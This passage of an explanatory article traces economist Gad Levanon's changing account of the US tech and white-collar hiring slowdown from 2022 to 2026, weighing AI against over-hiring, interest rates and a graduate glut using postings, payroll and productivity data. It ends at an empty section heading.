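# Gad Levanon on the white-collar and tech hiring slowdown and AI's part in it

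## The fall in office hiring and Levanon's reading of it, 2022 to 2024

Since 2022, US employers have advertised far fewer jobs in software and many other office occupations, even though unemployment has stayed fairly low. Economists disagree about why. Some point to generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request. Others point to the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, higher interest rates, or companies learning to run with fewer people. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a US labor research group, has written about the slowdown since it began, and his explanation has changed over that time.

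Levanon measured job vacancies before he took up the slowdown in office hiring. He has a doctorate in economics from Princeton and spent 18 years at the Conference Board, a business research group. According to the Burning Glass Institute's biography, *Gad Levanon*, he founded the Labor Market Institute there and led Help Wanted OnLine, a series on online job ads that The Conference Board (2024) publishes monthly with the data company Lightcast. He now publishes in Burning Glass Institute reports, on LinkedIn and in his Substack newsletter, Labor Matters, and contributes to Forbes and other outlets. In October 2022, for example, he forecast a recession in a CNN column, *The Fed doesn’t have a choice anymore. Get ready for a recession* (2022).

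### Postings, hires and jobs

A job posting advertises a vacancy and signals that an employer intends to hire, but it is not a hire or a filled job. For August 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2024) reports 8.0 million openings, 5.3 million hires and 5.0 million separations (departures of every kind). Employment changes only by the difference between hires and separations, which is small compared with any of the three figures.

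Job postings can fall sharply while employment barely changes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 programmers, and a tenth of them leave each year. In a boom year it advertises and fills 200 jobs while 100 people leave, so it ends with 1,100 programmers. The next year it fills only 100 jobs while 110 people leave, so it ends with 1,090. Postings have halved, but employment has fallen by only about one percent, without layoffs. A new graduate applying to the firm would still be right to say that the job market had become much worse.

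The same arithmetic applies to displacement by AI, in which an employer has fewer workers in a job because technology does part of the work. A firm can get there through layoffs or by not replacing people who leave. Separately, a fall in hiring may be cyclical, caused by the ups and downs of the economy and likely to reverse, or structural, caused by a lasting change in how people work or in who is available to do the work. Researchers studying this question often use AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is used for, but high exposure does not show that anyone lost a job.

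### The record from 2020 to mid-2025

Tech postings on the job site Indeed more than doubled between February 2020 and their peak in early 2022, then fell about as fast as they had risen. Layoffs followed, and Botros (2022) reported in early December that tech companies had laid off around 210,000 people that year. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies blamed fading demand after a period of very rapid hiring. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week before the report, so the chatbot is not a plausible cause of those cuts.

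During 2023 the hiring slowdown spread to other professional work. Bloomberg calculated that payrolls in industries with above-average wages, including tech, finance and professional services, peaked in May 2023 and then went flat (BenefitsPRO, 2024). In December, Axios (2023) reported that professionals were finding it harder to get hired than at the start of the year, even though unemployment was 3.7% and job cuts were low by historical standards.

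Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the job site's research arm, gives the most careful account of the postings. On July 11, 2025, tech postings were 36% below their February 2020 level, though software postings have since partly recovered. Nearly half of the net fall from the peak happened before ChatGPT's release.

People usually cite that last figure to argue against AI's role, and it is good evidence that something else started the decline. On an index where February 2020 is 100, postings fell from above 200 to 64. If less than half of that drop came before ChatGPT, the index was still above 130 when ChatGPT appeared. But this means the decline before late 2022 reversed only part of a boom. The entire fall below the pre-pandemic level came later, most of it by the end of 2023, and postings drifted slowly downward after that.

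The decline in postings was uneven across tech jobs. Of 149 common tech job titles, only 28 had more postings in early 2025 than before the pandemic. Postings for software engineers, the most common title, were down 49%, and those for web, Android and Java developers had dropped by more than 60%. Postings for machine learning engineers were up 59%. Employment fell much less than postings did. The number of people working in tech and mathematical occupations dipped 2% in 2024 and was still 19% above its 2019 level, compared with growth of 2.4% for all occupations. This is roughly the pattern at the imaginary firm above, on a national scale.

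Indeed's counts miss some job openings. In early 2025, Gergely noted in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* that Indeed listed 663 jobs at Microsoft when the company itself had more than 1,000 with "software" in them. He still trusts the direction of the series but doubts that it captures startups or the largest tech companies well.

### Four causes and the timing each implies

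The most obvious possible cause is pandemic over-hiring, the hiring of 2021 and 2022 that employers later judged excessive. If it were the main cause, the fields that boomed most should have fallen hardest, the fall should have begun before ChatGPT, and the weakness should end once companies have worked off the surplus. The first two hold. Software was the only field in Gergely's comparison where postings more than doubled, though banking came close, and software then fell furthest. The length of the hiring freeze is harder to explain, since it was in its third year by mid-2025. But tech employment was still so far above its 2019 level that the surplus may just have been slow to clear.

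Rising interest rates also fit the start of the decline. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates in 2022, which made it harder for young companies to raise money. If rates caused the decline, postings should drop from 2022 onward, including in other countries with rising rates, and pick up when credit gets cheaper. Gergely thinks rates explain most of the drop, but concedes that they do not explain why Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, all very profitable, also slowed their hiring.

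A US tax change is the weakest of the four explanations. Under Section 174 of the tax code as it stood in early 2025, companies had to spread the cost of software engineering over five years when calculating their taxable profit. Gergely dates the change to 2023 and would expect to see its effect only from early 2024, too late for a fall that began in 2022. An earlier start date would weaken that objection, but the change would still not explain why software postings fell in a similar way in the United Kingdom and France, which did not have the American rule.

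Indeed Hiring Lab compared tech postings with postings for work that has low exposure to AI, such as nursing, construction and food service. The ratio fell sharply between 2022 and late 2023, when few businesses used AI tools, and then held fairly steady as use spread. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if AI were the main cause. In that case, postings should have fallen gradually after November 2022 as more companies adopted AI, and high-exposure occupations should have kept losing ground to the rest. Local conditions also mattered. Tech postings were down 28% in Austin, where other postings had grown by 11%, and down 51% in Boston, where other postings had shrunk by 8%.

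None of this rules out AI as a partial cause. Indeed's economists point out that tech postings might have recovered without it, so AI could be prolonging a slump that other forces started. The idea is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can observe what postings would have done without AI. Gergely is doubtful that companies are hiring less because they anticipate productivity gains, but he thinks some may be waiting to see whether the gains appear. His example is Salesforce, which kept its number of engineers flat and credited AI tools, which it also sells, with a 30% gain in productivity.

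### Levanon's outlooks, November 2022 to December 2023

In late 2022, Levanon worried mainly about a shortage of workers. In his *U.S. Labor Market Outlook November 2022*, he wrote that record corporate investment in software and research during the pandemic had quickly created science and technology jobs. Job cuts had risen a little, mostly in cars, real estate and technology. He gave no separate cause for the tech cuts and did not mention generative AI. He forecast a recession beginning in 2023 and labor shortages for the rest of the decade, worst in blue-collar and manual service work.

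Two brief observations in that outlook turned out to matter more than its forecast. Levanon noted that because so many people were quitting, companies could shrink quickly without layoffs by leaving some openings unfilled. He also showed that the number of workers with a bachelor's degree was growing faster than employment in the occupations where most workers have one, a point he returned to in his 2025 report on young graduates.

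Levanon played down the tech layoffs that were in the headlines by March 2023. He wrote in the *US Labor Market Outlook March 2023* that layoffs in the economy as a whole remained low by historical standards. Again he did not explain the tech layoffs or mention AI. He called the pandemic growth in science and technology employment "a permanent expansion" and stressed that most of the added professionals worked outside the technology industries. He does not seem to have expected a long slowdown from over-hiring, which would be hard to reconcile with that view. He still thought a recession in 2023 was likely, though "far from certain."

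AI enters his account in July. In the *Labor Market Outlook July 2023* Levanon reported that tech layoffs had reached historic highs, well above those of the financial crisis, and admitted that the reasons "aren't entirely clear." He offered four possibilities:

- pressure to cut costs as global growth slowed
- over-hiring during a decade-long tech boom, which had left companies with underused staff
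- lower valuations and scarcer credit after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a major lender to tech companies
- plans at tech companies to use new AI tools and eliminate the jobs those tools affect most

He did not say how much weight each deserved. On AI, Levanon wrote only that tech companies "might already have plans," which is a guess about their intentions. His productivity figures gave little support to a stronger claim. Labor productivity had grown just 3.5% in the thirteen quarters since the pandemic recession began, much less than after earlier recessions, and he looked to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to improve on that in the future. National figures are a rough guide to any one industry, but growth this slow is certainly not what we would expect if machines were already doing a large share of the economy's work.

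The recession did not come, and by the *Labor Market Outlook December 2023* Levanon no longer expected one. He forecast "no landing" for 2024, meaning continued growth with inflation stuck above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. He wrote that the surge in tech layoffs "has concluded." Pay for management and professional workers, about 40% of the workforce, was still growing as fast as before, and nearly all the slowdown in wage growth was in jobs that do not require a degree. He did not mention AI or discuss hiring in tech. That same month, Axios found professionals struggling to get hired. Both can be true, since layoffs can end without hiring picking up, but Levanon was looking at layoffs and pay when the weakness was in hiring.

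### Generative AI in the texts of 2024

Levanon first wrote about the subject at length in a forecast, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Workforce*, which the Burning Glass Institute and the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) published in February 2024. He scored each occupation by how much its characteristics overlapped with what generative AI can do, then scored industries based on their mix of occupations and salaries. Mortgage and loan brokers scored highest at 3.909, just ahead of law offices at 3.906. Custom computer programming scored 3.775.

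Levanon argued that AI makes workers more productive, but demand for their output grows more slowly, so companies end up overstaffed. They cut jobs, or freeze hiring and let people leave. Profits then rise, competition pushes prices down, customers buy more, and hiring recovers "at least somewhat." He thought the cycle might take a decade or more. He also expected the workforce in affected occupations to age, as it had in shrinking occupations between 2006 and 2021, because few young people would enter them.

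The argument depends on the lag in demand. Levanon himself gave the standard counterexample, the cash machine. It reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch, but it made branches so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them, and the number of US tellers did not decline until 2011. If cheaper software or legal advice attracts new buyers as readily, the overstaffing will not occur.

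Exposure scores do not explain the fall in postings that had already happened, and Levanon did not use them to explain it. Accounting firms scored 3.859, higher than programming, yet in Gergely's figures for February 2025, accounting postings were 24% above their level of five years earlier, while software postings were about 35% below.

In the SHRM podcast episode *Gad Levanon on What GenAI Means for Jobs in the Future*, Levanon said there had not yet been "major layoffs just because of Generative AI." He expected workforce reductions but not mass unemployment, and he thought many of the reductions would come from companies that stop hiring and wait for people to leave. At a forum that month, he called generative AI one of the most important trends of the coming decade, but reminded the audience that labor shortages were happening at the same time (SHRM, 2024).

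In the *Labor Market Outlook April 2024*, Levanon came closest in these years to seeing AI's effect in the current numbers. Announced job cuts had risen early in the year, mainly in finance and technology, which he described as the two sectors most exposed to generative AI. He wrote that the rise "may reflect an embrace of technology" or, in tech, a shift of effort from other work to AI projects. The second explanation would mean that companies were cutting jobs to pay for AI projects, not that AI had replaced the workers.

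There are other reasons to be cautious about attributing the cuts to AI. According to the survey Levanon cited, only about 5.4% of US firms used AI at the end of February 2024, up from 3.7% the previous September, though the share in the information sector was 18.1%. Finance and tech were both exposed to AI, but software and banking had also had the two largest booms in postings, so a correction after over-hiring would have shown up in the same two places. Levanon observed that tech and financial stocks had gained while the cuts mounted, which suggests that companies were not cutting out of distress, but investors tend to like lower payrolls whatever the reason. He concluded that the cuts probably did not signal a downturn, and forecast that AI, along with immigration, would help the economy grow through 2025 as inflation eased.

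Levanon put more weight on productivity in later texts from 2024. In *Labor Shortages* (2024), slides for a meeting of the National Association for Business Economics, he reported a jump in productivity growth, a marked change from his complaints the year before. He predicted flatly that generative AI "will eliminate many office jobs." He was much less sure about the slowdown that had already happened, and headed his chart of tech employment with two questions: "Why did job growth slow down in tech? Productivity?" Even if productivity was the reason, AI's part would still be uncertain, since a company also becomes more productive when it cuts surplus staff and maintains its output.

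In *Labor Market Outlook August 2024*, Levanon and Guy Berger, the Burning Glass Institute's director of economic research, discussed the rise in unemployment from 3.5% to 4.3% over the previous year (Levanon and Berger, 2024). In its summary of their outlook, the institute attributed the cooling partly to immigration, higher labor force participation and productivity gains, and did not mention AI or tech hiring. Levanon and Berger thought a recession was unlikely for the moment but increasingly probable unless the Federal Reserve changed course. Wage growth was now slowing mainly in highly educated sectors, the reverse of what Levanon had reported in December.

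## The July 2025 report on young graduates and its four causes

Until 2025, Levanon had treated generative AI mostly as a force that would change office work later. In July of that year he and four co-authors named it among the causes of a decline that had already happened. Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025), in *No Country for Young Grads*, argued that a bachelor's degree no longer leads reliably to a professional job. They called the reasons structural, not cyclical. They gave four causes:

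- AI is taking over the tasks that junior employees used to do.
- Employers have kept staffing lean and hired cautiously since the pandemic.
- AI has sped up that change in staffing.
- There is a graduate glut, with the number of degree holders growing faster than the number of jobs that require a degree.

Matt Sigelman is the institute's president, and the other authors are Mariano Mamertino, Mels de Zeeuw and Gwynn Guilford.

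The report's first evidence of a decline is that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 5.2% in 2018 and 2019 to 6.2% in the two years to June 2025. Rates for people with less education had generally fallen since 2016 and 2017, according to the higher-education newsletter On EdTech. The College Fix article *Job market for recent college grads ‘deteriorating rapidly,’ new report finds* also quotes the report's findings that the unemployment gap between graduates and others was the narrowest in 30 years and that the layoff rate for young graduates had nearly doubled since before the pandemic.

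A rise of one percentage point is modest, and how alarming it looks depends on the comparison. The University of Richmond's *What the Headlines Get Wrong about the Job Market for College Grads* (2025) summarizes an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, who found that graduates entering the labor market still do better than new entrants without a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the occupations that shrank over the previous three years were more likely to employ young people without degrees. Still, the weakness among young graduates persisted into late 2025, when unemployment was about 5.7% for graduates aged 22 to 27, compared with 4.2% for all workers and 3.1% for graduates of all ages, according to Fortune (2026).

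### AI and junior tasks

The argument for the first cause draws on *The Expertise Upheaval*, a companion report that Levanon did not co-write. In it, Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025) argued that generative AI changes how people become good at their work. A junior analyst or consultant traditionally learns by doing research, first drafts, basic data analysis and routine correspondence. If AI does these tasks, an employer needs fewer beginners but still needs experienced people to judge the results. Levanon and his co-authors call the outcome a "Flipped Pyramid," because a team that used to be widest at the bottom becomes widest higher up.

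The evidence comes from the share of job postings that ask for three years of experience or less. Between 2018 and 2024 that share fell from 43% to 28% in software development, from 35% to 22% in data analysis and from 41% to 26% in consulting, according to the report's figures as given by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells résumé software. The company adds that total postings in these fields stayed flat or grew while senior hiring remained stable.

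Those last two statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose there were 100 software postings in 2018, 43 of them junior and 57 senior. If the total stayed at 100, senior postings must have risen to 72, an increase of about a quarter. If senior postings stayed at 57, the total must have fallen to about 79. Postings with no stated experience requirement could account for some of the difference. Which version is right matters because employers are replacing junior roles with senior ones in the first, but only advertising fewer junior roles in the second. A flat total also fits poorly with Indeed's count, in which software postings were far below their pre-pandemic level by 2025.

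Comparing 2018 with 2024 does not show when the change happened, and ChatGPT was available for only about the last two of those years. Ticong (2025), in *College Degree Advantage Shrinks to 30-Year Low As AI Does Entry-Level Work*, reports that the steep decline began in 2022 and extends to business operations, project management and finance. But interest rates also rose in 2022, and the hiring boom ended. Employers tend to ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful and less when workers are scarce. AI could explain the falling junior share, but so could an ordinary weak market.

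Other counts show smaller changes. The share of tech postings open to people with two to four years of experience fell from 46% in mid-2022 to 40% in mid-2025, according to Fortune. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that in several sectors the mix of entry-level, mid-level and senior postings had stayed largely the same for seven years.

### Lean staffing, with AI as an accelerant

The second cause, in Ticong's account of the argument, is that white-collar employers learned from the pandemic that they could operate with smaller, more experienced teams, and many never returned to their earlier staffing levels. They also became wary of training beginners because, during the Great Resignation, the period of very high quit rates around 2021 and 2022, a new employee might leave just as the training began to show results.

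This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. On EdTech complains that the report relies heavily on anecdotes from employers, such as accounts of managers who avoid hiring young people. A stronger test would compare firms that operated with fewer staff during the pandemic with similar firms that did not, to see whether the first group later hired fewer juniors. National figures on output per worker can show that companies produce more with fewer people, but not why.

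The third cause is again AI, this time because it makes lean staffing easier to maintain. Ticong cites a finding by the Nielsen Norman Group, a research firm, that programmers using AI tools were 126% more productive, and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI generates around 30% of the company's code. Neither figure measures employment. Programmers who work faster may take on more tasks, and someone still has to specify and check the code that AI writes. The figures show that AI could help a company manage with fewer juniors, but researchers would have to link a company's use of AI to its hiring to show that it has done so.

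Levanon ranked the causes differently when he spoke for himself in a BambooHR interview, *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*. He named only two main forces, AI and the oversupply of graduates. He allowed that some employers' reluctance to train beginners "could be an overreaction stemming from the Great Resignation," but said that the deeper forces were structural. The interviewer took this to mean that the Great Resignation had sped up the change without causing it. The report instead describes AI as speeding up a shift in staffing that the pandemic began. The difference matters for forecasts because employers' fear of resignations should fade once fewer people quit.

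### The graduate glut

The fourth cause, faster growth in the number of degree holders, does not depend on AI. Levanon had already noted it in November 2022. According to MyPerfectResume, the 2025 report forecasts that by 2034 the United States will have 7 to 11 million more college-educated workers than jobs requiring a degree. Sigelman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that, as a result, students end up unemployed or "taking jobs that don't require a degree." A year after graduating, 52% of the class of 2023 were underemployed in this sense, including more than a quarter of graduates even in engineering.

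The 52% shows how common underemployment is, but data from one class cannot show that it is rising or that a glut of graduates is the reason. Counting jobs that require a degree is also a problem, because employers change the requirement. According to Burning Glass figures in Marketplace (2025), only 19% of executive assistants have a bachelor's degree, yet 65% of job listings for the role ask for one. For computer network support specialists, the figures are 39% and 70%. Marketplace's *Overeducated and underemployed* (2025) explains this partly by the supply of graduates, since employers ask for degrees because more applicants have them. A forecaster who counts the jobs whose listings ask for a degree will therefore find a smaller glut than one who counts the jobs whose work needs one.

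A glut should also build slowly, since the number of graduates changes little from year to year. That fits the report's own chart, where, as On EdTech points out, a gap between young workers' unemployment rates was already growing in the late 2010s. But a glut does not explain a sudden drop in junior postings after 2022. More graduates would compete for the same jobs and more would fail to get one, but that alone would not reduce the number of young people an occupation employs.

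### Hiring less because AI is coming

Levanon describes two ways in which AI reduces junior hiring. He told BambooHR that inexperienced workers offer "primarily the skills that AI can also perform." He also said that employers think AI will soon automate many jobs, so they see no reason to hire and train a new graduate today.

The second route could reduce hiring before the technology works, because hiring a beginner is an investment. Suppose a new graduate costs a firm $30,000 more than they produce in the first year, then produces $15,000 more than they cost in each of the next four. Over five years the firm gains $30,000. A manager who expects AI to take over the job after two years would instead expect a loss of $15,000. An experienced hire who produces more than they cost from the first month would still be worth hiring. The calculation depends on the manager's forecast, which may be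 wrong, and not on what AI can do now. Fear of resignations could discourage hiring in the same way, since a graduate who quits after two years leaves the firm with the same loss.

A fall in junior hiring in 2023, when few companies used AI, could still be a response to AI, but showing this requires evidence about what employers believed and whether they acted on it. The best available evidence goes against Levanon. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) cites a randomized experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers concluded that more white-collar work could be automated than they had thought, but they did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of roles and more spending on training. Because the experiment measured stated plans rather than actual hiring,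 it weakens Levanon's second route without ruling it out.

Levanon expected "a prolonged period of weakness" in office jobs. He asked how the world will get economists if nobody hires research assistants, and predicted that more people will go to graduate school instead of starting in junior jobs. He compared the change to the decline of manufacturing in the Midwest and parts of the South, but thought this one would be less severe because it would not be concentrated in particular regions.

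### Payroll records and unemployment claims

The best evidence of a change specific to young workers comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

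These figures give the study's main result, that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. If both groups start at 100, the exposed group ends at 89 and the less exposed group at 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The 19% is a relative shortfall, not the share of jobs lost, and a little under half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The same measure showed a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

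Several findings favor the report's first cause. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. A glut of graduates alone could not explain it, because the number of young people in the exposed jobs fell. The evidence on layoffs fits less well, since the Burning Glass report stresses a near doubling of layoffs among young graduates, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that departures of any kind played little part.

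Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and ADP's sample contains too many large firms and occupations exposed to AI. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. Most important, the gap shrinks when they control for how much education an occupation requires. Exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs, so anything else that hurt the market for new graduates would look much like an effect of AI. But if AI works mainly by taking over graduate work, controlling for education would hide part of its effect.

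Frank and colleagues dispute the timing of the effect attributed to AI. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate the risk of unemployment in each of 22 broad occupational groups. Risk in the groups most exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward. The rise also followed interest rates. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when the researchers left rates out of their statistical model, but the effect disappeared when they included them.

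This is a serious problem for dating the start of the decline to November 2022, but less so for the claim that young people aren't getting hired. Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so unemployment claims would largely miss the reduced hiring that the Stanford team found. Risk was also at a post-pandemic low in early 2022 and has since returned to roughly its earlier level, which looks more like a rebound than a new crisis.

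To study graduates, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes had, and the gap opened before ChatGPT. They also fell behind in well-paid jobs, which suggests that graduate hiring was weak in general. A third analysis, based on course syllabi, is relevant to Levanon's remark about young people's skills. After ChatGPT, graduates whose programs covered more AI-exposed tasks found work faster than other graduates. The effect is small, and students choose their own programs, but if AI had made those skills worthless, we would expect the opposite.

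Interest rates explain the early part of the decline better than the later part. The LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024, but the Stanford gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues in Fortune (2026) that the sectors exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to rates, trade uncertainty and slowing immigration, and that companies had barely begun to use AI when the gap appeared. This explains well how the gap began, but not why it keeps growing mainly among the young.

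### Junior and senior vacancies

If AI replaces beginners, junior postings should fall relative to senior ones in the same occupation. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, tested this with Lightcast's database of US job ads. They counted software developer postings that asked for three years of experience or less as junior, and those that asked for four or more as senior. Both kinds were falling at the time, but they found that junior vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

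They then compared junior developers with juniors in other computing occupations and found that the developers had lost 11% to 13% more ground. They found no clear change among mechanical engineers, whose work is less exposed to AI. The average experience employers asked for in developer postings also rose, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, almost entirely because employers asked for more in ads with the same job titles. Knowing about AI did not protect beginners, since the number of junior postings in which employers asked for AI skills fell by nearly half, from 1,915 to 1,029, between October 2022 and October 2024.

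The speed of the change is a reason for caution. Westby and colleagues find the shift almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company could have reorganized its work around the tool. Changing expectations could have caused a shift that fast, but so could a cooling market in which employers suddenly had their pick of experienced developers. They also mention that junior vacancies were losing ground to senior ones across industries from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

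Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used the same database and reached a different result. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the bank's blog Liberty Street Economics, they found that postings in occupations exposed to AI began falling behind others before 2022, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, junior and senior postings moved roughly in parallel. They concluded that AI may contribute to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause. They also noted that firms in the New York region more often report retraining workers in exposed jobs than hiring fewer of them.

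The two studies differ in what they count:

| | Westby and colleagues | Liberty Street Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Software developers | All occupations above a cutoff for AI exposure |
| Junior posting | Asks for three years of experience or less | Lightcast labels it junior, using information in the ad |
| Main comparison | One year before and after ChatGPT's release | Quarterly, 2018 to 2025 |

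A shift confined to software could disappear in an average across many occupations. The definition of "junior" may matter even more. Suppose a company advertises for a "software engineer" with three years of experience in 2022, then runs the same ad in 2023 but asks for five. The vacancy changes from junior to senior in the first study, but it may stay junior in the Liberty Street Economics analysis, depending on how much weight Lightcast gives to the title. Since the rise in required experience came almost entirely from ads with unchanged titles, this difference could explain a good part of the disagreement. The number of postings labeled junior could then keep pace with the number labeled senior, even as new graduates qualify for fewer of the junior ones.

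## Early 2026: office industries that grow while they cut jobs

In early 2026 Levanon turned from young workers to the industries that used to hire them. In *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, he asked why the US economy was growing at a solid pace while adding hardly any jobs. He argued that office industries had become productive enough to grow without hiring, and rejected the common answer that the economy was weaker than it looked. If those productivity gains last, he wrote, hiring may not "snap back" just because growth continues.

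Levanon calls finance, insurance, information (software, media and similar businesses), and professional and business services the white-collar core. For each quarter, he divides the group's inflation-adjusted GDP by its number of employees. An industry's GDP is the value of what it sells minus the value of what it buys from other businesses. He warns that this output per worker is a rough measure, because it is based on employees rather than hours worked and because the output and employment statistics define industries differently.

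For decades, output and employment in the core rose together except in recessions. After 2022, employment peaked and edged down while output kept rising. Levanon then compared growth in output per worker in the core and in the rest of the private sector, both over one year and over six years, which smooths out short swings. The core pulled ahead on both measures, while six-year growth elsewhere stayed fairly stable. This is useful evidence because a cause that affected all employers alike should have raised output per worker everywhere.

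Levanon argued that office industries can grow while cutting jobs because they do a lot of repeatable work, such as handling documents, checking compliance, supporting customers and screening job applicants. Companies can standardize and automate this work, so they can do more of it without more staff. He called AI "a plausible contributor" and did not claim to have measured its effect.

### How large the gain is

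Levanon presented the change in charts, but its size can be estimated from published figures. The growth rates in the release he used, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026), compound to a rise of roughly 10% in the core's output between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*, published in February 2026, reports that employment had fallen 1.9% since its peak in November 2022. Together, these figures imply that output per worker rose about 12% (110 / 98.1), or roughly 4% a year. The employment figure runs a few months later than the output figure, but this makes little difference.

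Most of the gain comes from higher output, since output per worker would have risen 10% even if the core had cut no jobs. The growth was also very uneven:

| Industry | Growth in output, late 2022 to third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Information | 22% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 11% |
| Finance and insurance | 6% |
| Management of companies | 4% |
| Administrative and waste management services | −2% |
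| Whole economy | 8% |

The information industry produces about a fifth of the core's output but accounts for nearly half of its growth. It employs less than a tenth of the core's workers, about 2.8 million people in January 2026 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Information* (2026). Without information, the core's output grew by between 6% and 7%, slower than the economy as a whole. But Levanon's result does not depend on information alone, because even if that industry had lost every job that disappeared from the core, output per worker in the rest of the core would have risen by more than 6% in under three years.

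More than a third of the core's growth came in two of the eleven quarters, the second and third of 2025. That timing fits a growing contribution from AI better than the slower growth of 2023 does. But two quarters is a short period, and the estimates could be revised. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter, while the economy's total income, which should in principle equal GDP, grew at 2.4%.

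Levanon wrote in the post that the core accounts for more than 40% of US GDP, and Axios repeated the figure, but it looks wrong. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis release, the industries he names make up about 27%. The share reaches 40% only if real estate and rental businesses, which he doesn't list, are included. Adding them would lower the core's output growth only slightly, to about 9%, so the main finding would still hold. The core's share of employment, which Axios puts at 20%, matters more for the effect on the job market.

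### The shortfall of 2.3 million jobs

According to Axios, the core added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. In the three years to early 2026, it lost an average of 191,000 a year, while private employment outside the core rose 4.1% from November 2022. Axios calculated that the core would employ 2.3 million more people if the pandemic had never happened and hiring had continued at its 2010 to 2019 pace.

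The size of the shortfall depends on where such a trend starts. The change from gaining 569,000 jobs a year to losing 191,000 is 760,000 a year, or 2.28 million over three years. A trend that starts from the peak in late 2022 therefore gives almost exactly the published figure. But it would be a poor baseline, because it treats everyone hired in the boom as part of normal employment and then counts the correction as missing jobs.

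Axios's wording, however, describes a trend that starts before the pandemic, and the numbers are consistent with that too. Six years of growth at 569,000 a year would have added about 3.4 million jobs by early 2026. A shortfall of 2.3 million would mean the core had about 1.1 million more jobs than at the end of 2019. Since the core had lost roughly 600,000 jobs from its November 2022 peak, it would have been about 1.7 million above its 2019 level at that peak, nearly the same gain as the old trend would have produced by then.

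The two starting points therefore give the same answer only if the core was close to its old trend at the peak. If Axios did start from 2019, this counts against the over-hiring explanation, because by this measure the core as a whole had not hired too many people. Software companies may still have over-hired while other employers in the core lagged behind. Companies may also have needed fewer people than the old trend implied.

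The trend may be too steep, because 2010 to 2019 was a long recovery from a deep recession. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a later estimate of 1.5 million, based on the path from 2005 to 2019, which includes that recession.

Data revisions also matter. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Professional and Business Services* (2026) put December employment in that industry, by far the largest in the core, at 22.52 million. The bureau later revised this to 22.37 million, a reduction of 145,000 jobs, or about a quarter of the core's whole decline. By October 2026 the bureau counted 22.60 million jobs in the industry, less than 1% more than in January. The industry is no longer shrinking, but its slow growth is not the snapping back that Levanon doubted.

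### The three-step account

Axios also offered a history of how companies came to need fewer office workers:

1. In 2023, companies realized that they had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and cut back.
2. In 2023 and 2024, they streamlined and automated their work to cope with fewer staff, and found that they could keep trimming labor costs.
3. In 2025 and 2026, they either saw AI extending those savings or expected it to do so soon.

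Axios gave this account in its own voice and did not attribute it to Levanon, although the article is largely about his work. In his post, Levanon wrote about automation and redesigning work, and did not mention pandemic over-hiring. The later steps in Axios' account resemble the July 2025 report he co-wrote, in which AI speeds up a move to lean staffing that was already under way. His institute also seems comfortable with the account, since the Burning Glass Institute's summary of the article, *1 big thing* (2026), repeats over-hiring, streamlining and automation as the reasons for the decline. In June, Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) named much the same causes, again in its own voice, and described the part due to AI as "anticipatory cost-cutting."

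The account is plausible because it explains why employment could start falling before AI was useful and keep falling afterward. This also makes it hard to test, because an early fall fits the first step and a later one fits the third, which holds whether or not AI works. Only company-level records of AI use and job cuts could distinguish between the steps.

### Other ways to raise output per worker

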